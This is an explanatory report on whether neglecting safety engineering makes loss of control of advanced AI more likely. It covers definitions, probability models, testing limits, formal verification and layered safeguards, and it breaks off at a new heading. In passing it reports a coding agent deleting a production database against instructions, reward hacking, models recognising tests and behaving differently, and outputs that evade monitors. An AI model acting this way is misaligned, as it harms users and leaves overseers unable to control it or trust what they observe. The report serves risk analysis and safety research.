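# Does neglecting safety engineering raise the probability of losing control of advanced AI?

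## What the question asks and why it is hard to measure

In discussions of AI safety, loss of control means that people can no longer constrain, correct or stop an AI system in time to prevent serious harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research survey guided by more than 100 experts, notes that Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised versions of this concern. California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI now require developers to assess the risk, but *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) argues that neither text defines loss of control fully enough for consistent oversight.

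Safety engineering means finding hazards in advance, building safeguards against them, testing, monitoring and learning from failures. Aviation, nuclear power and the chemical industry have practiced it for decades. AI companies do some of the same work, under commercial pressure to release products quickly. The question is whether neglecting that work makes loss of control of advanced AI more likely, and this causal link is hard to establish.

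### The AI terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Leading companies run internal models stronger than any they offer the public, so outside researchers usually study models a little behind the frontier.

An agent is an AI model that acts through tools over many steps, with little human direction. It can edit files, run programs, use websites and pass subtasks to other agents. A reader can ignore a chatbot's mistake, but an agent may have deleted something by mistake before anyone notices.

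Companies train models partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure rewards some of the attempts, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more common. This can reinforce reward hacking, in which the model scores well in a way the designers did not intend, such as finding the stored answer to a test instead of solving the problem.

Misalignment, the wider term, means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The researchers could not have told from its training scores whether it was aiming for the coin or the spot, because both aims led to the same behaviour in training.

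An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Some evaluations measure skills such as hacking. Others put the model in a staged situation and record whether, for example, it switches off a simulated monitor. Models now regularly recognise that they are being tested, so good behaviour in an evaluation may not carry over to ordinary use. A sandbox is a computing environment meant to isolate an agent from other systems and the internet. Evaluators depend on sandboxes because dangerous behaviour during a test could cause real harm if it affected outside systems.

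### Safety engineering and its neglect

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety*, a summary of the military's standard practice, lists eight elements that run from the start of a program to the scrapping of the equipment: document the approach, identify hazards, assess the risk, find ways to reduce it, apply them, verify that they reduced the risk, formally accept the remaining risk, and manage it for the rest of the system's life.

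At an AI company, safety engineering consists of six activities. Hazard analysis means listing, before anyone builds or releases a system, the ways it could do harm and the conditions that would allow it. Safeguards are measures that prevent, detect or limit a failure, such as a sandbox or a rule that a human must approve certain commands. Testing covers the safeguards as well as the model. Monitoring continues after release because people use systems in ways that testers did not anticipate. Incident response includes the plan for shutting an agent down and undoing what it did, and the investigation afterwards. Independent review means that someone whose pay does not depend on the launch checks all of this work.

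Testing gets most of the public attention, but it is only part of safety engineering. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object to the habit of arguing that a model is safe to release because its developer looked for problems and found none. They write that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that bird-strike tests are one step among many.

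Neglect means leaving out safety work that was known and feasible. It takes the form of skipped steps, ignored warnings or avoidable gaps in testing. For example, managers at a company with a new coding agent might skip a step by giving the agent access to internal code before the audit that company policy requires, and scheduling the audit for later because a deadline is close. If monitoring software flags the agent's repeated attempts to reach the internet from its sandbox, an engineer might ignore the warning, marking the alerts as noise and letting the run continue. The company might also leave an avoidable gap in testing by trying the agent only on one-hour tasks before giving it jobs that last for days, even though longer tests were feasible.

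These examples are plausible. Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed a generic frontier company from public documents and found that it allowed temporary deployment before an audit and excluded some categories of code from monitoring. Whether such arrangements amount to neglect depends on what else the company could have done. Failing to prevent a hazard that nobody could have foreseen is not neglect, nor is failing to run a test that nobody knows how to build.

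### Competing definitions of loss of control

An AI policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called loss of control "poorly defined to date". The main disagreement is over whether people can get control back.

Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" only for cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". Their glossary keeps an older wording, "no clear path to regaining control", which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also uses. Other researchers tend to read the first definition as describing a permanent loss of oversight, although "extremely costly" implies that control might be regained.

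Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, prefer a spectrum. Working at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, they went through 130 publications, found 40 scenarios of loss of control and judged only 12 of them concrete enough to put a price on. They placed the 12 along two axes: severity, which is how many people suffer and how badly, and persistence, which is how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Out of this came three degrees:

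- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, below roughly $1.4 billion in damage, a threshold they adapted from a US government assessment of national-level risks.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage that people can contain, though with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, with human extinction as the example.

Stix and colleagues' vocabulary is more useful than their chart. They used the same estimate of economic damage for both axes, so the chart cannot distinguish a short catastrophe from a slow one of equal cost.

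Whether an incident counts as loss of control can depend on the definition. In one case, a coding agent wiped an entire production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. This arguably qualifies under the EU code, which refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", but not under the standard of the *International AI Safety Report*, because people regained control without much trouble.

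Carlucci and colleagues define loss of control in a way that an engineer could check against a particular company. Under their definition, control is lost when people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes that AI makes to a developer's code, infrastructure, evaluations or deployment within the time needed to prevent serious harm. The time limit is the valuable part, because an off switch that takes an hour to work cannot prevent damage that happens in ten minutes.

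Their definition applies inside AI companies. This report extends it to AI systems in general and uses "loss of control" to mean a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, correct or stop an AI system in time to prevent serious harm, whether temporarily or permanently. Including temporary losses makes more evidence relevant because, unlike permanent losses, they can be studied. But findings about temporary losses may not hold for permanent ones, so applying them to permanent losses requires a separate argument.

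### The claim as a comparison

Let L stand for a loss of control during some fixed period, such as a year of running one model. The claim is then

P(L | neglect) > P(L | care)

where the bar means "given". Other things are equal: the same model does the same work with the same access. The inequality does not imply that loss of control is likely, or that care rules it out. Engineers use the term residual risk for whatever danger remains after the precautions, and they accept that it never reaches zero. Neglect adds a part that the company could have removed.

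The condition "other things equal" matters because a company that has done careful safety work may use that work to justify releasing a stronger model or giving an agent wider access. The total danger could then rise even if every precaution worked as planned.

The claim that neglecting safety engineering leads to loss of control is nearly true by definition if every accident counts as a loss of control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) draws on a school of safety engineering that treats accidents in general this way, as cases where a system leaves the safe limits that a controller should keep it within. To keep the claim testable, researchers have to identify neglect by what a company left out, before they look at the outcome.

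Safety measures can also backfire. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, an essay by a former ExxonMobil engineer in a Machine Intelligence Research Institute series, gives an example. A test shows developers that a model deceives, and they train the model until it passes. The training may have removed the deception or made it harder to detect. Bengio and colleagues report early results of this sort, in which penalising a model for evading oversight led to outputs that evaded the monitor instead. So for at least some measures, evidence is needed to tell whether they raise or lower the risk.

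It helps to split the probability into three factors. For control to be lost, a model must take a dangerous action (A), the safeguards must fail to stop it (F), and people must fail to recover in time (N):

P(L) = P(A) × P(F | A) × P(N | A and F)

As an invented example, suppose a careful company faces a 10% chance of a dangerous action, a 5% chance that its safeguards then fail, and a 20% chance that its staff do not recover in time. Multiplied together, these give a 0.1% chance of losing control. A careless company runs the same model, so the chance of a dangerous action is still 10%. But it never tested its safeguards, which fail 20% of the time, and it has no shutdown plan, so recovery fails half the time. Its chance of losing control is 1%, ten times as high.

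Better training lowers the first factor, sandboxes and approval rules lower the second, and fast monitoring and a rehearsed response lower the third. Speed matters a good deal for recovery. In the generic company that Carlucci and colleagues describe, monitoring runs 30 minutes behind the agent, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) includes the case of several AI systems that interact too fast for people to intervene.

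The claim could fail for a future model that no safeguards could contain, however well a company built them, because neglecting them would then change almost nothing. The MIRI essay leans toward this view of hostile superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. It argues that mitigation would mostly fail and that the only real precaution is not to build such a system. On that view, neglecting safeguards matters mainly for models that people can still contain, while the risk from other models depends on whether anyone builds them.

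Loss of control also does not always follow a single chain of events. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay based on a 2026 conference talk, describes a process of breaches and escalations in which each breach can weaken the oversight that would have caught the next. In passive loss of control, people gradually hand over decisions until they can no longer take them back. No single dangerous action starts this process, and the three factors describe it poorly.

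### Why counting cannot settle it

We cannot measure the effect by comparing rates of permanent loss of control at careful and careless companies, because neither group has had one. That record is weak evidence of safety. If the yearly probability were constant, ten years without an event would still be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a probability as high as 26% a year. As the MIRI essay points out, refinery engineers can draw on years or decades of failure data, but nobody has such data for the worst AI outcomes. Carlucci and colleagues add that there is no established framework for breaking the paths to loss of control into steps and assigning numbers to them, and that tests of what models tend to do are still too immature to supply those numbers. The three factors above organise the argument, but nobody can yet estimate their values.

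Temporary losses of control and near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not) are more promising to count. Some have already happened, including the 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But companies with stronger models face more danger, because their agents can do more damage, and more scrutiny from safety teams, outside testers and journalists. A raw comparison could easily show the most incidents at the companies that do the most safety work, much as a hospital with excellent surgeons can have a high death rate because it takes the sickest patients. A company that does not monitor its agents will also have few incidents to report, and companies keep much of what they learn about their own models private.

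Controlled experiments avoid some of these problems but have others. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 studies of traits such as deception, self-preservation and reward hacking, and judged the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible". This grade describes the strength of the evidence, not the probability of losing control. None of the 19 studies did well on external validity, which is whether a result would hold outside the laboratory. This may be unavoidable for the most dangerous traits, because a fully realistic test would itself be reckless. The studies also covered models only up to mid-2025, and the most advanced models have changed a lot since then.

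Several kinds of partial evidence remain. Mathematical proofs can identify what no amount of testing could show, which helps separate avoidable gaps in testing from unavoidable ones. Risk models, including hazard analyses of AI companies, describe what would happen without a given safeguard if the models' assumptions hold. Economic models explain when competitors gain by cutting safety work, but not how much danger the cuts create.

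Accident investigations connect real disasters to particular omissions, but they lack comparison groups because investigators rarely visit plants that skipped the same step without an accident. Trials and statistical studies in other industries have comparison groups and come closest to measuring an effect, though the people and machines they study are quite unlike an AI agent. Experiments on AI models can add or remove one precaution and hold the rest fixed, but only in artificial conditions. The incidents of 2026 happened to real AI systems outside such conditions, but they are few and have no control group. Company records can show whether neglect occurs and how often, to the extent that companies disclose it, but on their own they cannot show what would have happened if the work had been done.

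## Can complex software be tested exhaustively?

Complex software cannot be tested exhaustively, because even a very simple function can have more possible inputs than anyone could run. For example, a function might add two 64-bit whole numbers, a standard size on modern computers. Each number has 2^64 possible values, which makes 2^128 pairs, or about 3.4 × 10^38. A machine that checked a billion pairs a second would need about 10^22 years, several hundred billion times the age of the universe. Most real software also has memory, so its response can depend on what happened earlier, and the number of cases grows with every step.

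Testers therefore run a sample of the possible cases. The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said in 1969, "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." A passed test shows only that the program handled that case.

The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no tool can determine for every program, by reading its code, whether it can ever misbehave. Rice's theorem applies to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Suppose a perfect checker could tell whether any program ever deletes a file. For any program X, we could write a new program that simulates X without touching any real files and then deletes one. The new program deletes a file only if X eventually finishes, so the checker's answer would reveal whether X finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work this out for every X, so the perfect checker cannot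 exist.

Although Rice ruled out a universal checker, engineers can often prove things about a particular program, especially if they wrote it with a proof in mind. A tool that sometimes returns "unknown" can also be very useful.

### What a clean test record proves

If testers can only sample, the next question is how much a sample proves. Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of its runs, and that the runs are independent of each other. The chance that n runs in a row all succeed is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time, set that chance to 0.05:

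(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three: after n runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. (The figure of 26% a year for ten uneventful years, in the previous section, comes from the same equation, solved exactly because ten is too few for the shortcut.)

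Suppose a company tests an agent on 10,000 tasks and sees no dangerous action. The 95% upper bound on the rate of dangerous actions is then about 3 in 10,000. If customers give the agent a million tasks a day, that bound allows up to 300 dangerous actions a day. The true number may be much lower, or zero, but the company can't tell from these tests. Lowering the bound to one dangerous action a day would take three million test runs without a dangerous action, and lowering it to one every ten years would take about 11 billion.

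A sample can easily miss a rare fault. If the agent does something dangerous once in a million tasks, 10,000 tests have about a 1% chance of catching it, but customers would run into it about once a day.

Aviation has had stricter targets for decades. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite the usual requirement for civil airliners of fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failure conditions per hour of operation. Even at that rate, 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure. The requirement formally excluded software faults, an exemption Littlewood and Strigini considered unreasonable.

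Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to demonstrate such reliability by testing. At 10^-9 failures an hour, a tester should expect to wait a billion hours for a single failure, or about 114,000 years on one machine. Their own example, from their work at NASA, is ten times stricter, allowing a 10^-9 chance of failure over a ten-hour mission. Testing to that standard would take 1.14 million machine-years, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running side by side. One observed failure is also too little for a good estimate. By the rule of three, a company that wanted 95% confidence in the hourly target would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 machine-years.

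Copies of a model are much easier to obtain than flight computers, so an AI company could log a billion hours in six weeks by running a million agents at once. But someone has to decide whether each run was correct, and Butler and Finelli note that this often takes longer than the run itself. The billion hours would also have to resemble real use.

By their formula, systems that act rarely need less testing. If a system receives one input a month and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, the same ten-hour target needs only 16 days of testing. They warn that such figures are optimistic, because slow systems usually take longer to process each input. Still, an emergency shutdown mechanism is a system of this type, and a company can learn a lot about one with little testing. After 3,000 successful drills, the upper bound on its failure rate is one in a thousand, provided that the real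 emergency resembles the drills.

### Why fixing bugs does not get there

Engineers fix the faults they find in testing, so software improves before release. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to examine whether these fixes could make software reliable enough in a practical amount of testing time. One program failed on 98% of inputs after its first fix, 11% after its second, 0.26% after its third and 0.08% after its sixth. They extended the trend and calculated that the program would meet the ten-hour target after 23 fixes, but that finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

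Littlewood and Strigini saw the same pattern in a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, while the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, and the remaining ones cause failures only rarely. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so strictly speaking the failure-free record has to start again after every change.

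Their best-known result concerns a system that has never failed. Someone who has no other information about the system and has watched it run for t hours without failure should give even odds that it will fail within the next t hours. In general, the chance that it survives another s hours is

t / (t + s)

So after 1,000 quiet hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another 10,000 is about 9%.

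Before testing begins, a company knows how it built the system, and perhaps that its earlier systems worked well. Littlewood and Strigini accept that such knowledge counts, but they show that to conclude after 1,000 hours of testing that a system will probably run for a million hours, one must have been almost as confident before the test. A good record with earlier products does not justify that confidence. Starting from ignorance, after n successes in n attempts, the expected chance that the next attempt succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a company with eight flawless releases, this gives 90% for the ninth. Even that figure is generous, because it assumes the new product is similar to the old ones.

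Another idea is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and use the majority's output. If three versions each fail independently once in a million runs, at least two will fail on the same run about three times in a trillion. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether failures are independent by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. Butler and Finelli report that shared failures were much more frequent than independence would predict. Some inputs are hard, and different programmers make mistakes on the same ones. Layered safeguards around an AI model face a similar problem.

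### Covering more than a sample

Engineers do have methods that cover whole classes of cases, and each one relies on an assumption about the software.

Combinatorial testing assumes that failures need only a few conditions to coincide. For example, a microwave oven might fail only when the power is on high and the timer is at 20 minutes. Testing every pair of settings would find that fault. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) checked how often this assumption holds by analysing 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and comparing them with earlier studies. In 109 recalls of medical devices, testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97% of the flaws, and the most complex flaw needed four conditions. In an early web browser and a web server, no failure needed more than six conditions. *Our Research Program*, a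 page from NIST, the US standards agency where Kuhn works, reports that the limit of six has held across thousands of failure reports.

Testing every combination of four input values takes far fewer tests than testing every possible setting. A device with 20 inputs of 10 values each has 10^20 possible settings, but only 48,450,000 combinations of four inputs and their values. Each test sets all 20 inputs, so it covers 4,845 of these combinations at once. With perfect efficiency 10,000 tests would be enough, and Kuhn and colleagues estimate about 20,000 in practice.

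Combinatorial testing requires inputs that have few distinct values or fall into groups that behave alike, and failures that don't depend on complicated sequences of events. Some failures do depend on them, such as that of the Mars Pathfinder lander, where a complex series of events left critical processes blocking each other. The data also have a selection effect, since a fault that needs ten conditions to coincide may never have been reported. Even so, the method is worthwhile for ordinary software. It is much less suited to an agent, whose behaviour depends on long sequences of events and whose input is mostly free text.

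Bounded exhaustive testing assumes that most faults show up on some small input. The tester picks a size limit and tries every valid input below it. In *Software Assurance by Bounded Exhaustive Testing* (2005), Coppit, Yang and colleagues applied this method to Galileo, a program NASA used to estimate the reliability of spacecraft and other systems. They generated more than 250,000 inputs and compared Galileo's answers with those of a simpler reference program they had written.

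The tests found faults in Galileo, in the reference program and in the written specification. In one case, two methods that the literature described as equivalent gave different answers. An expert found that the original journal article said the methods agree only if failure probabilities are small, an easily missed condition that everyone had forgotten. A few hundred hand-picked tests might well have missed this, because nobody suspected a problem there.

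Coppit and colleagues still concluded that a successful run could not rule out any class of fault. They had aimed to test inputs with up to six events, but they already knew of problems that appear only with 15 or more.

### Formal verification

Formal verification is a mathematical proof, checked by computer, that a program meets a written specification. A proof can cover an unlimited number of inputs because it applies to all of them at once. Suppose a loop reads a list one item at a time, with a counter that starts at zero, goes up by one and stops before it reaches the length of the list. A short proof shows that the loop never reads past the end of a list of any length, which testing individual lists could not establish.

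For a long time, formal verification took too much work to be practical. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system). According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its model Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the company Theorem. The researchers started with fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. They turned 239 of these tests into general statements that the program exits normally for any input under 64 megabytes. Claude wrote the proofs, and the proof checker Rocq verified them. The proofs cover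 every possible input below that size, a number with more than 150 million digits.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, puts the proofs at about 180 million lines and says that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. Proof therefore exposed faults that years of automated testing had left in the same libraries.

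The guarantees hold only for single-threaded programs on a mathematical model of Linux and of RISC-V, a type of processor, and they do not rule out other kinds of bugs. But a week later, Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presented a proof that covers a whole program running on x86 processors, which are harder to model and much more common.

The specification is a bigger problem, because a proof shows that a program does what the specification requires, and the specification can be wrong. Many requirements are harder to state correctly than "this program never crashes." In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used AI agents to audit a collection of programming problems used to measure how well AI writes verified code. They found arguably wrong specifications in 80 of its 161 entries, all of which the collection's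 creators had accepted.

Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a proof applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may not match the real world. They thought that proofs did not yet give practically complete assurance for any real problem. This is now too pessimistic for memory errors in ordinary libraries, but the gap between description and reality remains.

### Why AI models are harder to test

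An AI model has no complete specification. A tester can check whether a program added two numbers correctly, but nobody has written down the right response to every request a person might make. Developers describe the behaviour they want in ordinary words such as "honest" and "harmless". A proof checker cannot use these words, and two careful people can disagree about whether a given answer fits them.

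The inputs are also open-ended. Models read text in chunks called tokens, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 possible inputs of 100 tokens. Agents routinely read inputs thousands of times longer. Most of these inputs are gibberish, but the meaningful ones are still too numerous to list, and they do not break down into 20 settings of 10 values each. Many models' outputs are also partly random, so testing an input once does not show how the model will respond to it next time.

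Engineers in other fields can often rely on continuity. If a bridge carries a ten-tonne truck, it will carry a nine-tonne truck. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software engineers cannot rely on this, because software fails under particular combinations of events rather than when some measurable stress gets too high. AI models have the same problem. A model may refuse a dangerous request but comply when it is reworded.

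The rule of three assumes that tests are a random sample of real use, which is often false for an agent. Tests tend to be short, because long ones are expensive, while customers may let an agent work for days. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing something dangerous at each step. It would do so in about 1 in 1,000 tests of 100 steps, but in about 1 in 10 jobs of 10,000 steps. This calculation assumes that the chance per step stays constant, but a long job may also lead to situations that never come up in the first hour. Some users are also attackers, who search for an input that works instead of drawing inputs at random, so no average failure rate describes what they will find.

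### Models that recognise tests

A clean test record is even weaker evidence of safety if the model recognises tests and behaves differently in them. Suppose it recognises half of 10,000 tests and behaves well in those only because it recognises them. Then only the other 5,000 provide evidence, and the upper bound on dangerous actions doubles from 300 a day to 600. Even this estimate is optimistic, because the tests that matter most, such as those that give the model a chance to disable a monitor, may be the easiest to recognise.

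*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. The models judged 746 transcripts of AI conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition would score 1. The scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. All three companies have since released stronger models.

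These scores measure what models can do when asked, not how often they consider the question unprompted or whether they act on the answer. The real-use transcripts came from public sources and may differ from a company's private traffic. The method also assumes that models answer honestly, which Li and colleagues did not test. They found that the choice of material matters a good deal. The model that produced a transcript accounted for 11% of the variation in ratings of real-use transcripts, although it should have made no difference.

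Evaluators can read what a model writes while it works and look for remarks about being tested, but this method is becoming less reliable. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of tests and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5%. But the share of runs in which the model mentioned being tested without being asked fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. An evaluator who counted only these remarks would have concluded that the newer model recognized tests less often.

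*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether a frontier model was misaligned, because the model kept mentioning that it was being tested.

It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites one experiment in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested in a model's written reasoning changed how often the model acted covertly. In another, on openly available models, the same kind of change had at most small effects on the answers. Recognition can also shift results in either direction. Li and colleagues note that a model might behave well because it is under observation, or badly because it has worked out that nothing in a simulation is real. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that behaviour in real use will be worse by some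 fixed amount. They have to measure recognition for each model and each test, and report it with the results.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

The rule of three uses only whether each run failed, while newer methods also record how close each run came to failing. For a given request, researchers estimate the probability that a model produces a harmful answer, even if that probability is one in a million and no harmful answer appears in the test. They then use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers apply to floods. For example, the highest river levels in a town's 50-year record help engineers estimate how high the river could rise in a 500-year flood, even if the town has never seen one.

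*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) applies this idea to predict how risk grows as a model answers more requests. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) gives a simple version of the calculation. Let F be the share of requests whose risk of a harmful answer is below some threshold. The chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds the threshold is

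1 − F^n

If 99.99% of requests are below the threshold, 10,000 new requests have a 63% chance of including at least one above it. The researchers tested their approach on 7,725 requests (309 questions in 25 wordings each). They used 30% of these to make the forecast and the rest to stand in for real use, and found that they could model the risk of the held-back requests.

This is progress, because a company can learn about a one-in-a-million event without running millions of tests. But both parts of the experiment drew their questions from the same set, so it did not show what happens when customers ask for something new. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* acknowledges that its method assumes future requests will resemble past ones. It recommends small trial releases and continued measurement after launch, so that developers can correct the forecast as evidence comes in.

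Butler and Finelli warned that a statistical model that works well for fairly common failures may be wrong for extremely rare ones, and that nobody can check this without running the test the model was supposed to replace. The same objection applies to the new forecasts, so they are most believable when they extend only modestly beyond the data. They are also no help if the AI model detects that it is being tested, because the measured probabilities would then describe its behaviour under observation.

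### Which gaps count as neglect

Some gaps in testing are not due to neglect, because no company can try every input or prove a failure rate as low as 10^-9 an hour from a few weeks of trials.

Other gaps in testing result from a company's decisions. A company can measure how often the model recognises that it is being tested, run the shutdown procedure a few hundred times before it is needed, and keep the testing period at its planned length when a deadline approaches. Skipping this work when it is feasible is neglect. The impossibility of exhaustive testing does not excuse it, because none of this work requires testing everything.

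The line between the two kinds of gap moves as methods improve. In 2020, no one could reasonably have blamed a company for not formally verifying its sandbox software, given how much work verifying seL4 had taken. After October 2026, that omission is harder to excuse, at least for components of the size and type that Claude verified. The model inside the sandbox still can't be verified this way, because nobody can yet write a specification for it.

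Incomplete testing is still worth doing because it finds faults, often serious ones. Anthropic built an agent that works out general rules a piece of code should obey and then tries many inputs to break them. It found bugs in NumPy, SciPy and Pandas, three of the most widely used Python packages, without approaching full coverage. Diminishing returns also mean that the earliest fixes help most. In the program that Butler and Finelli analysed, the first three fixes removed nearly all the failures. This was a single program in an experiment, but faults that often cause failures are generally the easiest to find. A company that skips basic testing therefore misses the easiest and largest reduction in risk, and gives up much more than one that stops after a long and serious effort.

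More testing is not automatically better, though. *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) compared tests that hunt for bugs with tests that imitate normal use, based on how reliable a program would be after its developers had fixed everything the tests found. In the paper's mathematical models, either approach could produce the more reliable program. Hunting for bugs can find many faults that would almost never matter in practice, while tests that imitate normal use tend to reveal the most frequent failures first. The analysis counts all failures as equally harmful, which is a serious omission for loss of control, because a very rare failure may be the one that matters. This is a reason to keep hunting for rare failures deliberately.

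They also had to assume that developers repair the faults that tests reveal, because testing alone doesn't change the software. An AI company can respond to a bad result by retraining the model, restricting its access or delaying its release. If it does none of these, the probability of losing control is the same as if it had never run the test.

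## How risk models treat a missing safeguard

Testing cannot show that a safeguard will never fail, so engineers usually use several, an approach called defence in depth. An AI company might run a coding agent in a sandbox, require human approval for risky commands, have a second model watch the session, and keep a team ready to shut the agent down. The psychologist James Reason compared such layers to slices of Swiss cheese, because an accident gets through only when the holes in all of them line up.

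The simplest risk model has n safeguards, each of which fails to stop a dangerous action with probability p. If the failures are independent, the chance that all of them fail is

P = p^n

With p = 0.1, four safeguards let through 1 dangerous action in 10,000. If the company leaves one out, the other three let through 1 in 1,000. P, the middle factor in the three-factor breakdown of loss of control, is the chance that the safeguards fail once a model has taken a dangerous action, so it rises tenfold. If the other two factors stay the same, the chance of losing control also rises tenfold.

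Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, use the same formula to explain why mediocre safeguards can be worth combining. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, and their failures are independent, all ten would fail together once in ten billion attempts, far less often than a single safeguard that fails 1% of the time. But if all ten fail in exactly the same circumstances, the risk is still 10%, and the company could drop nine of them without increasing it.

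### Common causes

A common-cause failure is one event or weakness that defeats several safeguards at once. In 1975, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama set fire to the material sealing a cable passage. The fire disabled all of one reactor's emergency cooling systems because their cables ran close together. At an AI company, an AI agent that obtained an administrator's password might be able to switch off the sandbox, the approval rule and the monitor.

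Let c be the probability of a common cause that defeats every safeguard. The rest of the time, the safeguards fail independently as before:

P = c + (1 − c)p^n

With p = 0.1, the chance that every safeguard fails is:

| Number of safeguards | No common cause (c = 0) | Common cause (c = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.99% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.099% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.0099% |

Dropping from four safeguards to three multiplies the risk by ten if the safeguards have no common cause of failure, but raises it by only about 9% if there is a 1% chance that a common cause makes them all fail.

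The fourth safeguard is still worth having. Losing it lets through about nine more of every 10,000 dangerous actions in either case. The relative increase is small in the second case only because the common cause already lets through 100. If a single uncontained action could do grave damage, nine more matter regardless of how many there were before.

Omitting a safeguard raises the risk most at a company with few others. Even with the common cause, going from two safeguards to one multiplies the risk by more than five. At a company that already has four, halving c would nearly halve the risk, while adding a fifth, sixth and seventh safeguard would together reduce it by less than 1%.

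Neglect can therefore raise the risk without removing any safeguard. Suppose a company saves time by giving the agent's tools, the monitor and the approval system the same credentials, and this raises c from 1% to 5%. The risk then rises about fivefold, although an auditor would still count four safeguards.

Nuclear engineers often estimate c by assuming that some share of a component's failures come from causes that would disable its backups too. A tenth is a common starting assumption when they lack better data, and a tenth of p = 0.1 gives the 1% in the table. They can correct the assumption with failure records. AI companies don't have such records, so nobody knows the value of c for a sandbox, a monitor and a human reviewer.

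Safeguards can also share some of their weaknesses without always failing together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact formula for two AI models that check the same claims. If both have the same error rate p, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

P(both wrong) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 0.1, the chance that both are wrong is 1% if their errors are independent, 3.7% if the correlation is 0.3, and 10% if they always make the same mistakes.

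### Whether AI safeguards fail together

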